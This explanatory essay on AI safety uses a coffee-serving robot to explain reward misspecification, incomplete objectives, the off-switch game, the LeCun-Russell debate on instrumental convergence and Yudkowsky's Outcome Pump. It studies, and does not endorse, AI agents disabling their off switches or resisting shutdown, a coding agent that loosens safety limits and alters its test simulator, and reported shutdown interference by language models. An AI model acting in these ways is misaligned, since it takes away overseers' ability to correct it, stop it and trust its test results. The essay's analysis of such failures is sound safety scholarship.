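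Throwing the coffee belongs under both headings, because it gets the coffee to the customer in a way that defeats the purpose of his order, and it also burns him.

The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, because the one that fixes the loop at the coffee machine does not help the cat. The loop comes from rewarding steps along the way, a technique called reward shaping. To prevent it, the designers can give each stage of the job a value and reward only changes in that value. If switching the machine on earns 1 point, switching it off loses 1. Going round the loop then earns nothing and still takes time, so the robot has no reason to do it. DeepMind notes that shaping rewards without this structure can change which behaviour scores best.

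In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues looked for a general heuristic against side effects, so that nobody would need to list every one. Their example is a robot that must move a box without breaking a vase, scratching the furniture or bumping into people. They tested whether agents avoid side effects in small grid games. In one game, the agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and a careless route causes an irreversible change. *Parenting* (2019) describes a similar game, in which the agent reaches its goal fastest by pushing a box into a corner from which the agent can never move it.

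Most such rules compare the world after the robot has acted with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, and penalise the difference, even when people wanted the change. Robohub's *learning preferences by looking at the world* gives the example of a robot asked for coffee. Making coffee affects the water and the coffee maker, so the robot might go out and buy a cup instead. The rule also wouldn't stop the barista from serving the wrong person, because handing over a cup doesn't disturb the café more than it should.

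*Parenting* relies on human judgement for both problems. A person compares short clips of the agent's behaviour and would never prefer one in which it does something obviously bad, such as throwing the coffee. But somebody has to watch the clips, and *Social Impact* points out that people don't want to evaluate a deployed robot continually.

Even a perfect scoring rule might not protect the café's first customers. If the robot learns by trial and error, it may have to throw some coffee to discover that throwing loses points. Faculty calls this unsafe exploration and treats it as a separate problem from a badly specified task.

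### When neglect has no floor

In all these examples, the score leaves out something valuable, but the examples don't show how much harm that can do. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, built a mathematical model to find out when an incomplete goal makes people worse off than they were before the machine started.

In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, such as speed, safety and comfort, each measured by a number. Her utility, a number for how good the world is by her own standards, rises whenever any attribute rises. The robot's objective function includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and it rises whenever any of those J rises. All the attributes share a resource limit, so beyond a certain point one can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot changes the world gradually,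 always within the resource limit, and in the long run makes its objective as high as possible.

The paper's own example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a utility of 16. The designers tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Utility rises at first, reaching its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at zero, which brings utility down to about 14.1, less than at the start.

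If the process converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the objective includes, and raise its score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this isn't necessarily a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable.

In the website example, the damage stops at zero. Pushing diversity below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them, because the square of a negative number is positive. For unlimited damage, the robot must be able to keep trading. Suppose the café has just two attributes, speed and care, and any point added to one comes off the other, so that together they can total at most zero. Zero is an ordinary standard of service, and negative numbers are worse. Each point that an attribute loses doubles the harm it does, so the total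 harm is

harm = 2^(−speed) + 2^(−care),

and the owner's utility is minus that. She starts with speed at −2 and care at 2, a café with excellent manners and very long waits. The harm is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. She tells the robot to maximise speed.

| Speed | Care | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 4.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 4.25 |
| 5 | −5 | about 32 |
| 10 | −10 | about 1,024 |

The robot improves the café until speed and care are equal, then undoes the improvement. When speed reaches 2, the café is as badly off as it was at the start, and after that the harm grows without limit as long as care can keep falling.

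The main theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalises this. For any level of utility, however low, maximising the incomplete objective must eventually push utility to that level or below if a neglected attribute can fall far enough. This holds whichever attributes the designers included and however the robot searches for improvements. In the café, a floor of −10 for care is low enough to guarantee harm of at least 1,000. If care cannot fall below −1, however, the harm ends at 2.5, and the incomplete goal leaves the owner somewhat better off.

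The theorem also needs a condition on what people value, which is roughly that any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or bad. The café meets this condition because extra speed matters less to customers the faster the service already is, while each further loss of care hurts more. If a point of speed always made up for a lost point of care, the condition would fail, because the robot could keep trading care for speed forever without making anyone worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Without it, there is at least one incomplete objective that a robot could pursue to the limit while utility kept returning to an acceptable level.

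#### Remedies with proofs

If the robot must leave every neglected attribute exactly as it found it, any rise in a suitably written objective is a rise in utility, because nothing else has changed. But with the café's speed at −2 and care at 2, the robot has no spare resources and cannot improve anything without changing care. It could help only a wasteful café, such as one with speed at −5 and care at 2, by raising speed to −2 and cutting the harm from about 32 to 4.25. It is also hard to build a robot that leaves alone a long list of things nobody has told it about.

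Another remedy lets the person look at the world at regular intervals and then change the objective or switch the robot off. This alone doesn't guarantee an improvement, because in the worst case the robot sacrifices a great deal of care for a tiny gain in speed before she first looks, so her only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume the robot is efficient, meaning it sacrifices a neglected attribute only as much as the gain elsewhere requires. The person then builds the objective from the attributes that yield the most utility per unit of resources, and revises her choice as the world changes. They prove that each step is an improvement, provided the robot doesn't change the world too much between looks.

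In the café, an extra point of speed is at first worth sixteen times as much as an extra point of care. If the robot shifts one point a day from care to speed and the owner checks every evening, she can stop it when both are at zero. If it shifts ten points a day, she finds speed at 8, care at −8 and a harm of about 256.

Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible outcome. At each step, the objective includes the attributes on which resources do the most and the least good, and the robot keeps all the others unchanged. Resources therefore keep moving to where they help most, until no further move would help. This result requires the assumptions of both remedies, and the robot must not hinder the person's attempts to change its objective.

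The barista with four actions meets only some of the theorem's conditions. Its score omits most of what the owner values, and time is a shared resource, since handling the coffee gently takes seconds that count against the score. Customers surely care less about the tenth second saved than about being scalded. However, the robot can't keep sacrificing other things for speed indefinitely. Once the coffee is in the air, more carelessness gains it nothing, and one thrown cup can do only limited damage. The theorem would apply more directly to a robot that ran the whole café for years and could always find something else to sacrifice for speed.

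### How much the owner would have to say

The patches also raise the question of how much information a safe score needs to contain. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies consequentialist objectives, which score only outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. The barista's score is consequentialist because it counts whether the coffee arrives and how many seconds that takes. The alternative is to score actions directly, for example by how closely the robot imitates a human barista. A robot that imitates humans wouldn't throw the coffee, but it also wouldn't discover a better way to serve it.

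In Marklund and colleagues' account, the danger comes from competence. They compare two kinds of ignorance. A humanoid robot with an untrained controller falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective rearranges the world to suit that objective, and the result would probably look nothing like the world people need. They set a safety threshold between the values of these two outcomes and count anything below it as catastrophic.

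Their theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that the objective must contain about what people really want if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold on average:

information ≥ D ÷ p.

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. D measures how far the safety threshold lies above the value that an arbitrary objective would achieve. If V is the threshold and q is that lower value plus a margin for its variability, then

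D = V log₂(V ÷ q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V) ÷ (1 − q)).

The division by p is there because a single named safe outcome may turn out to be impossible. The objective therefore has to cover alternatives, and the lower p is, the more of them it must cover.

With V at 0.5 and q at 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the objective needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. That is smaller than many photographs, and developers could easily supply it. But for a coding agent that works for a company, Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

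But describing a whole future takes much more information than picking out a safe one. If one future in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough to pick one out. The formula yields terabytes only if safe futures are extremely rare. They may be, since most ways of rearranging the contents of a café would leave it in rubble, but the theorem takes that rarity as an input and doesn't prove it.

The argument also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A penalty for scalding one customer would then give the robot no information about whether it may scald the next. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups with the same value, and argue that the requirement can stay just as large if similar outcomes are about equally hard to bring about. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. So the case against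 writing a safe score in advance is weak for a robot that can only serve coffee and strongest for agents that can reach a vast range of very different futures.

Like Bengio and colleagues, they doubt that designers can rule out every failure in advance, though they accept that known failures can usually be patched. In one of their examples, a coding agent manages an energy grid and is scored on reducing outages and passing safety tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which sensors trigger when readings pass a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. This reduces outages but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

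Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Suppose the agent gains points for its objective but loses them for straying from a harmless starting behaviour. Under a mild condition, some combination of objective and optimisation strength does better than the starting behaviour alone, however little information the designers can supply. Developers already do something similar when they penalise a language model for drifting too far from an earlier version during training, or stop training early. Like a quantiliser, the agent gives up some of the possible benefit in exchange for safety. The law doesn't specify the right strength for a given case, so the owner would still have to find out how strongly her robot can optimise before it starts throwing the coffee.

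### No superintelligence required

The barista only has to compare four numbers to select the throw, whereas the paper-clip argument assumes a machine that can outwit people and gather resources on a planetary scale. A spreadsheet that sorted the actions by score would also put the throw at the top, without any concept of a customer, any plan beyond the current order or any interest in power.

Animals can exploit a badly chosen reward too. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes a captive dolphin in Mississippi that received fish for bringing litter to its handler. The dolphin hid litter in a corner of its pool and tore off small pieces, so that one find earned several fish. The handler presumably wanted a clean pool but was rewarding the number of pieces.

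Intelligence still affects how bad such an error can get. *Concrete Problems* suggests that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated to hack its reward dangerously. The barista can only hurt people within throwing distance, and it does nothing to protect its badly written score, unlike Stuart Russell's coffee robot, which disables its own off switch. The barista's owner would hear about the first scalded customer within seconds, so the common reply that people would notice such a fault and fix it is most convincing in this case.

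## The robot sent for coffee and its off switch

In his June 2016 *Scientific American* article *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, Stuart Russell described a robot that, unlike the barista, would resist being switched off. Its sole directive is to fetch coffee, which it can't do if somebody switches it off on the way. It therefore has a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. People usually quote the example as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and Russell used it again in his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

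A robot sent for coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off even if it has no survival instinct. In lecture slides hosted by MIRI, Russell says that death "isn't bad per se" for a machine, but makes the coffee hard to fetch. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, staying switched on would help with almost any other goal too.

### One coffee and a thousand

Suppose a robot scores 1 for delivering a coffee and 0 otherwise. There is a 1 per cent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way, and it can disable the switch without any penalty. Its expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables it. A robot that maximises its expected score will therefore disable the switch, even if the chance of being switched off is only one in a million.

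The advantage is only 0.01, so a small risk is enough to reverse the choice. If tampering with the switch had a 2 per cent chance of breaking the robot, the expected score would be 0.98 and the robot would leave the switch alone. But the advantage grows with the length of the job. Suppose the robot has 1,000 trips to make, with a 1 per cent chance on each that somebody switches it off for good. It can expect to deliver about 99 coffees with the switch working and all 1,000 with it disabled. It would then tamper with the switch even at a 90 per cent risk of breaking itself, because a 10 per cent chance of delivering 1,000 coffees gives an expected total of 100.

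*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that makes the point more generally. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what else happens. An agent that meets the theorem's conditions will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

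The theorem predicts that the agent will try to make shutdown less likely, but not how hard it will try. A robot that attacks its owner fits the theorem, but so does one that politely asks her to leave the switch alone and so cuts the chance of shutdown from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent.

### Whether anyone would be so stupid

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, thought this worry was misplaced. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American on 26 September 2019, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They said humans have both because of how they evolved, but AI systems never went through natural selection and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct.

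Russell replied in a Facebook thread, which a post on the forum LessWrong preserves as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent's actions move it between states and earn it rewards. This agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off, and it has a button that switches off the human. The best policy includes pressing that button, however small the risk of being switched off, even though nobody gave the agent any hatred or desire for power.

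LeCun answered that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguard terms. He compared the argument to warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but nobody would leave out the brakes. He also said the robot would have no reason to preserve itself once the coffee arrived, and that people can add new terms to the objective when they see bad behaviour. Finally, he argued that a second machine built only to stop a rogue one would win if it had similar computing power.

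He is right about a single trip, because a robot that is sure it has delivered the coffee has no further reason to stay switched on. A robot with 999 trips still to make does have a reason. So does a strict maximiser, because it is never quite sure that it has succeeded, as the attempts to limit the paper clips showed.

The safeguard term also works in the small example. If the designers subtract 0.02 for touching the switch, disabling it scores 0.98 and the robot leaves it alone. For the robot with 1,000 trips, the penalty would have to be more than 901. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) reports the same dependence in a toy simulation where a learner can switch off the supervisor who interrupts it. The learner does so once its reward for care falls below about 0.82 times its reward for its own activity, so the reward for care has to rise with whatever else the learner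 stands to gain. A penalty for touching the switch also doesn't cover locking the door to the room where the owner keeps the remote control, so the designers would have to patch the score one action at a time, like the café owner.

Zador questioned whether killing the human is the best solution. A robot that isn't all-powerful would risk retaliation, and an all-powerful one could put an impenetrable force field around its switch and leave everyone alive. Russell replied that killing is the best solution in the model as he defined it, and that people are also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off. The robot would kill only if doing so had little downside for it and nothing milder worked as well, so Zador's objection does weaken that part of the argument. The robot would still have reason to guard its switch.

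Russell answered the charge of stupidity by saying that people build machines with the wrong objective all the time. He calls the usual approach the *standard model*, which *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes as people defining the objective and the machine doing the rest. LeCun had mentioned in the thread that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this "makes my point for me". Facebook's platform wasn't very clever, but it reached billions of people for hours a day, and capable engineers had still given it the wrong objective.

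LeCun found the same story unremarkable. In his view, bad side effects emerged and the company took measures to correct them, as societies do with laws. The episode partly supports both men, since it is good evidence that competent people will choose a bad objective for a powerful system and also shows them replacing one. But the system that ranked posts, unlike the coffee robot, had no way to interfere with the engineers who rewrote its objective. LeCun relies mainly on people being able to update an objective, and the coffee argument gives a reason why a more capable machine might not let them.

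By the end LeCun thought they probably agreed that nobody can foresee every consequence of an objective, and that people must therefore be able to change it. The remaining question was how likely people are to accidentally build a powerful system whose objective they can't change. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. Alex Turner, who studies when seeking power is the best policy, later complained on his website, turntrout, that the debaters needed to address how probable it is that seeking power is optimal, or that a system will learn to seek it, and that none of them had.

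LeCun also said that essentially no AI system of 2019 was autonomous, so the debate amounted to "arguing about the sex of angels". That has changed. Migliarini et al. (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, cite tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which some tool-using language models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to complete a task. Russell described this behaviour, but the tests don't establish his explanation for it. Migliarini et al. also ask a small model to choose between continuing and stopping, and they caution that a choice to continue doesn't demonstrate a motive of self-preservation.

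### A coffee carrier or a servant

A month after the debate, another LessWrong post, *Fetch The Coffee!*, asked what kind of robot people are supposed to imagine. One candidate is the "Javan Roomba", a robot vacuum cleaner with a cup holder on top. Its programmers have decided in advance whose coffee it carries and whether it may freeze the coffee to avoid spills. It may occasionally scald someone's ankle, but it poses no larger danger.

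The other candidate, the Promethean Servant, can carry out requests that nobody trained it to handle. The same machine can fetch coffee, ask Sandra whether the two o'clock meeting is still on, or look for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. It has to work out that the coffee should be liquid, that the route shouldn't pass through Timbuktu, and that a downloaded picture of coffee won't do. According to the post, it is odd to suppose that a machine could get all of this right and still consider a coffee run successful if somebody dies during it.

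According to the post, the thought experiment combines the Roomba's crude goal with the servant's frightening abilities. The arithmetic holds for any maximiser that can tamper with its switch. The Roomba can't, because its designers gave it no such action, so it is harmless however crude its goal. The argument needs the servant's general abilities because, to be dangerous, the robot must be able to discover for itself that the switch matters and find a way round it.

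The argument also needs the servant to have a fixed goal of its own. That goal is to fulfil requests, and the servant fetches coffee only because it was asked to. A reader who commented on the post thought this made matters worse. If the designers' measure of a fulfilled request is slightly wrong, the servant could fetch coffee perfectly upstairs while breeding creatures in the basement that constantly make requests it can easily satisfy. The servant also still has a reason to resist being switched off. If it scores a point for each request it fulfils, it gains one point by shutting down when its owner asks, but gives up every later point.

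The post's best defence of LeCun is that some safeguards may come automatically with general intelligence, because whatever principles let the servant work out what people mean by coffee might also rule out killing someone to get it. According to the post, such a servant would also almost have to be uncertain about what a request means. Russell wants to base safety on that uncertainty.

### The off-switch game

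Russell's 2016 article proposes three principles. The machine's only purpose is to realise human values, it starts out uncertain what those values are, and it learns about them from the choices people make. The formal version is an *assistance game*, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's utility, but only the person knows what it is.

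*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to the off switch. The robot has a plan and three options. It can carry out the plan at once, without consulting the person. It can switch itself off, which scores 0. Or it can tell her the plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the robot plans to make coffee with some expensive beans from the back of the cupboard. It thinks there is a 0.7 probability that this is worth +10 to its owner and a 0.3 probability that it is worth −15, because she may have been saving them. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15, or 2.5. If the robot waits and its owner always decides correctly, she allows the plan only when it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0, or 7. The robot leaves its off switch alone because waiting is worth more than acting at once.

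Waiting beats the next best option by 4.5, which is the expected loss from which the owner saves the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the person decides rationally, the robot's incentive to wait equals the smaller of two amounts:

incentive = min(expected gain from good plans, expected loss from bad plans).

Here that is the smaller of 7 and 4.5. The incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot gives some probability to both possibilities. This robot treats a press of the switch as evidence that the plan was bad, whereas the original coffee robot treats it as an accident. Since this robot cares only about what the plan is worth to her, it is better off stopped.

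### When waiting stops paying

If the robot is certain that the plan is worth +10, acting scores 10. Waiting for an owner who never makes mistakes also scores 10, so the robot has no reason to prefer either. But if she wrongly stops one good plan in a hundred, waiting scores only 9.9, and the robot bypasses her. Divided by ten, the scores of 9.9 and 10 match the original coffee robot's 0.99 and 1.

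An uncertain robot can put up with an owner who errs. If she makes the wrong decision with probability m, whatever the stakes, then waiting in the example is worth

0.7 × (1 − m) × 10 − 0.3 × m × 15 = 7 − 11.5m,

which is more than 2.5 as long as m is below about 39 per cent. The more confident the robot becomes, the fewer mistakes it tolerates.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which the robot acts |
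|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 7 | 39% |
| 90% | 7.5 | 9 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 1.5% |
| 99.9% | 9.975 | 9.99 | 0.15% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

Sometimes the robot ought to ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The car already has a good enough estimate of what it should do, and the toddler's presses would provide almost no information about its driving.

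For adults, "The Off-Switch Game" uses a model in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The chance that the owner lets a plan worth U go ahead is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U ÷ β)), where a higher β means a less reliable owner. With β at 5, she wrongly stops the +10 plan about 12 per cent of the time but lets the −15 plan through only about 5 per cent of the time. Waiting for her decision is then worth about 5.95, still far more than acting without it.

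When the robot's belief about the plan's value forms a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive a general formula:

incentive = σ² × s − |μ| × c.

Here s is the average rate at which the owner's chance of approving rises with the plan's value, and c is the chance that she overrules what the robot would have done on its own. The first term is the value of the information in her choice, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is the loss her interference would cause if she pressed the switch at random.

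A robot with no idea what its owner wants is safe but useless, because it doesn't know which plan to propose, so designers shouldn't make the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered its value, and the loss was steeper when it had more plans to choose from.

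Even a person who reasons perfectly can look unreliable to the robot if she knows less than it does. Suppose the robot has noticed that the beans will go stale tomorrow and has no way to tell her. It would be sensible for her to stop the plan, and for the robot to carry it out without letting her intervene. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues, who extended the off-switch game to such cases and found that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown. This matters most for very capable machines, which would often know things their owners don't. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lets the person send the robot a message about her preferences, and finds that she has no incentive to lie. Such messages give the robot more information about what she wants, but they can't include what only the robot has seen.

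Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out a limitation of their model, in which the switch is the robot's only source of information about the plan. Suppose the robot could disable the switch, check the owner's shopping records to find out whether she was saving the beans, and then decide. If the records were free to check and always right, this would be worth 7, compared with 5.85 for waiting for an owner who errs one time in ten. The robot would therefore disable the switch, even though it started out just as uncertain as before.

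### After the robot has learned enough

Russell's third principle has the robot learn from what people do, and as it learns, it moves down the table. Suppose it watches the owner with her coffee, and each thing it sees is three times as likely if she would welcome the expensive beans as if she wouldn't. After six observations, its confidence that she would welcome them has risen from 70 per cent to about 99.94 per cent. It would then bypass an owner who errs one time in a thousand. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference, because the robot stops deferring to her once it thinks it has learned enough.

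If the robot has learned correctly what she wants, that may be no great loss, since it will do what she wants slightly more reliably than she would herself. The harm comes when it is confident of something wrong that it has learned, because it then treats her pressing the off switch as human error.

Russell anticipates part of this in his article, where he says that the machine may never be completely certain. But the robot in the table stops waiting well short of certainty, at a point that depends on how often it thinks she errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have a better reply. Even a robot that knew a person's values perfectly might not know something she does, such as that the kettle is faulty, and could choose a course she knows to be disastrous. A robot that allows for this has a reason to wait, however well it knows her taste in coffee. The switch therefore stays useful for as long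 as people know things the robot doesn't, which is less reassuring for a superintelligence than for a household robot.

Researchers have begun to build assistance games on a larger scale. *The Oversight Game* describes AssistanceZero, a 2025 system that helped in the building game Minecraft without being told which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals was the right one. This is progress on inferring what people want, and it answers the complaint that assistance games are too hard to solve outside toy examples. It doesn't show what a capable assistant would do about its off switch once it had worked out the goal.

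### A sign error

Every version of the game so far assumes that the robot starts from correct assumptions. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens if the programmers got those assumptions wrong. In Carey's example, the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value the risky action has. There is a one-in-ten chance that the programmers have put a plus sign where a minus sign belongs in the scoring formula, which makes the robot count the −50 as +54.

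The faulty robot is still uncertain, as Russell recommends. It doesn't know whether the risky action is worth 2 or 54, but both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person advises. In 5 per cent of cases the formula is wrong and the action is bad, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Nothing in the game is actually worth more than 2, so the person would do better never to switch the robot on.

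A shutdown instruction doesn't help, because it would only give the robot evidence about whether the action was worth 2 or 54, and neither value is a reason to stop. The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remains true, but it assumes that the robot's beliefs are calibrated, and people most need an off switch when something in the machine has gone wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed faulty models as a subject for future work. *Human Control* (2023) later proved that an assistance-game robot shuts down when it should under four conditions, including that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows what the person has observed.

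Carey's alternative is to hard-code obedience to the shutdown instruction, so that the robot doesn't weigh whether to comply. The person advises the safe action and orders a shutdown if the robot does anything else. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. This works until the robot finds a way to avoid receiving the order, which a faulty robot has an incentive to do.

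The obvious fixes are fragile. If designers give the robot a large reward for shutting down, even robots that work properly shut down, and nobody gets any coffee. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would get by carrying on, a trivial advantage, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts, can tip its choice either way. Carey concludes that the shutdown mechanism should be a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is full of errors. The robot should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't supply one.

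*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game, in which the robot can also block its own shutdown or cause it. Its title names two requirements besides uncertainty. An agent with incomplete preferences may rank neither of two options above the other without regarding them as equally good. With non-Archimedean utilities, some things outrank any quantity of others. If obeying a shutdown instruction outranked coffee in this way, a thousand trips would give the robot no more reason to disobey than one, and the designers would not have to decide whether the penalty should be 0.02 or 901. They would still have to define disobedience, because a robot that locked the door before its owner could give the instruction would not have disobeyed it.

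## The rescue from the burning building: whether understanding a request is enough

In his essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a device called the Outcome Pump. Unlike a robot in an assistance game, it doesn't try to find out what its user wants, because it has no mind. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. If the user specifies heads and tosses a coin, the only toss anyone sees comes up heads. The pump can't break the laws of physics, and if the outcome is too improbable, it fails before the outcome can happen.

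The user can also set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. If heads triggers a reset 99 per cent of the time and tails 1 per cent of the time, a fair coin becomes 99 times as likely to land tails as heads. If resets become rarer as some quantity grows, the pump behaves much like a maximiser and tends to produce as much of that quantity as it can, even when nobody knows how much is possible.

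In the story, a man in a wheelchair is outside a burning building while his elderly mother is trapped inside. The pump doesn't accept instructions in English, but it has scanners and can match patterns. He shows it a photograph of her, sets it so that a reset becomes less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building, and presses Enter. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air, rapidly increasing her distance from the building.

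The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button and makes any future in which the user presses it extremely unlikely. As he reaches for the button, a burning beam falls out of the sky and crushes him. Pressing the button is only a proxy for regret, and killing the user prevents a press as reliably as satisfying him would.

### Repairing the wish

The man could have ruled out explosions by making a reset almost certain whenever the building's materials spread over too large a volume. In Yudkowsky's next version, the man's mother falls out of an upstairs window and breaks her neck. If the wish requires her to be alive, she may come out horribly burned. If it also requires her to be unhurt, a giant purple monster may carry her off and traumatise her, or she may end up on a desert island, cut off from everyone she knows.

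The wish also has to cover what may be sacrificed for the rescue. Yudkowsky thinks it would be acceptable for the family dog to die fetching a fireman, though better if it lived. He asks about trading a convicted murderer's life for the mother's, and whether it matters if the murderer dies trying to save her. He also asks whether her life is worth every existing copy of a Bach fugue. Few people have thought about these trades, but most would have an opinion.

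According to Yudkowsky, nobody has a ready-made rule against blowing up a building with their mother in it. They foresee that she would die and reject the plan, usually without noticing that they considered it. Someone who writes the wish as a list of rules has to record the result of every such judgement in advance. A brain is finite, so some finite description would cover all the judgements a person would make, but that description need not be short. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

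He also gives an example of experts overlooking an ugly solution. Some early biologists thought that if evolution favoured groups with small populations, individual animals would come to restrain their breeding. When researchers selected for small populations in the laboratory, the adults evolved to eat the young, especially young females. The biologists had considered only the solutions they would have used themselves.

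Replacing all the rules with the user's approval would leave him open to deception and manipulation. The pump could reset unless, an hour later, he typed a long password that he had promised himself to use only if he was satisfied. This would bring in all his judgements without his having to write them down, but he might type the password because a stranger had lied to him about his mother's condition or convinced him that she was better off dead. To prevent that, he would have to define deception and manipulation, which is no easier than defining a good rescue.

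### How hard the pump pushes

This pump can only select among outcomes that might have happened anyway, so the result depends on how likely each was to begin with. Yudkowsky's claim that no wish is safe with the pump is therefore too strong.

Suppose that, without the pump, there is a one in ten chance that a firefighter carries the mother to a lawn 50 metres away, and a one in a million chance that an explosion throws her 200 metres. The pump always resets if she stays inside. On a gentle setting, it keeps the lawn outcome one time in a hundred and the explosion every time. The lawn outcome then has a weight of 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand, and the explosion has a weight of one in a million, so the proper rescue is still 1,000 times as likely.

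On a steep setting, the pump keeps the lawn outcome only one time in a hundred million and the explosion one time in a hundred. The weights are now one in a billion for the lawn and one in a hundred million for the explosion, so the explosion is ten times as likely. The man's flawed wish is the same in both cases, so the disaster comes from how strongly the pump favours extra distance.

A gentle pump resembles the quantiliser, which also stays close to what would ordinarily happen. The pump works well for rescues, because firefighters often rescue people. It is less useful for curing Alzheimer's disease, because a cure is very unlikely to appear by itself next week. People hope to use powerful AI mostly for problems like Alzheimer's.

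### A system clever enough to know better

Many readers object that an advanced AI would be nothing like the pump, which blows up the building because it does not understand what a rescue is. They argue that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity would surely know that the man wanted his mother alive.

Bostrom offered a version of this idea in the 2003 paper that introduced his paper-clip maximiser. People who were unsure how to judge possible outcomes could ask a superintelligence to estimate what they would conclude after long and careful thought, with better memories and more intelligence. The same method could work out what someone meant by a badly worded request. But he warned that people still shouldn't be complacent about the machine's top-level goal. A superintelligence whose only goal was to make paper clips could work out exactly what people meant and have no reason to act on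 it, or even to report it truthfully.

Yudkowsky's essay has the same restriction. He writes that if a genie shares all your standards of judgement, you can safely ask it to do what you should wish for, and you hardly need to ask. Bostrom's method therefore helps people who already have a machine whose goal is to help them.

Richard Loosemore raised a more ambitious objection in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The title refers to a suggestion by the psychologist Gary Marcus, quoted in Sotala's *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015), that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. Loosemore considers such stories logically incoherent because the machine is supposed to understand human happiness better than anyone, yet it chooses a plan that contradicts nearly everything it knows about the subject.

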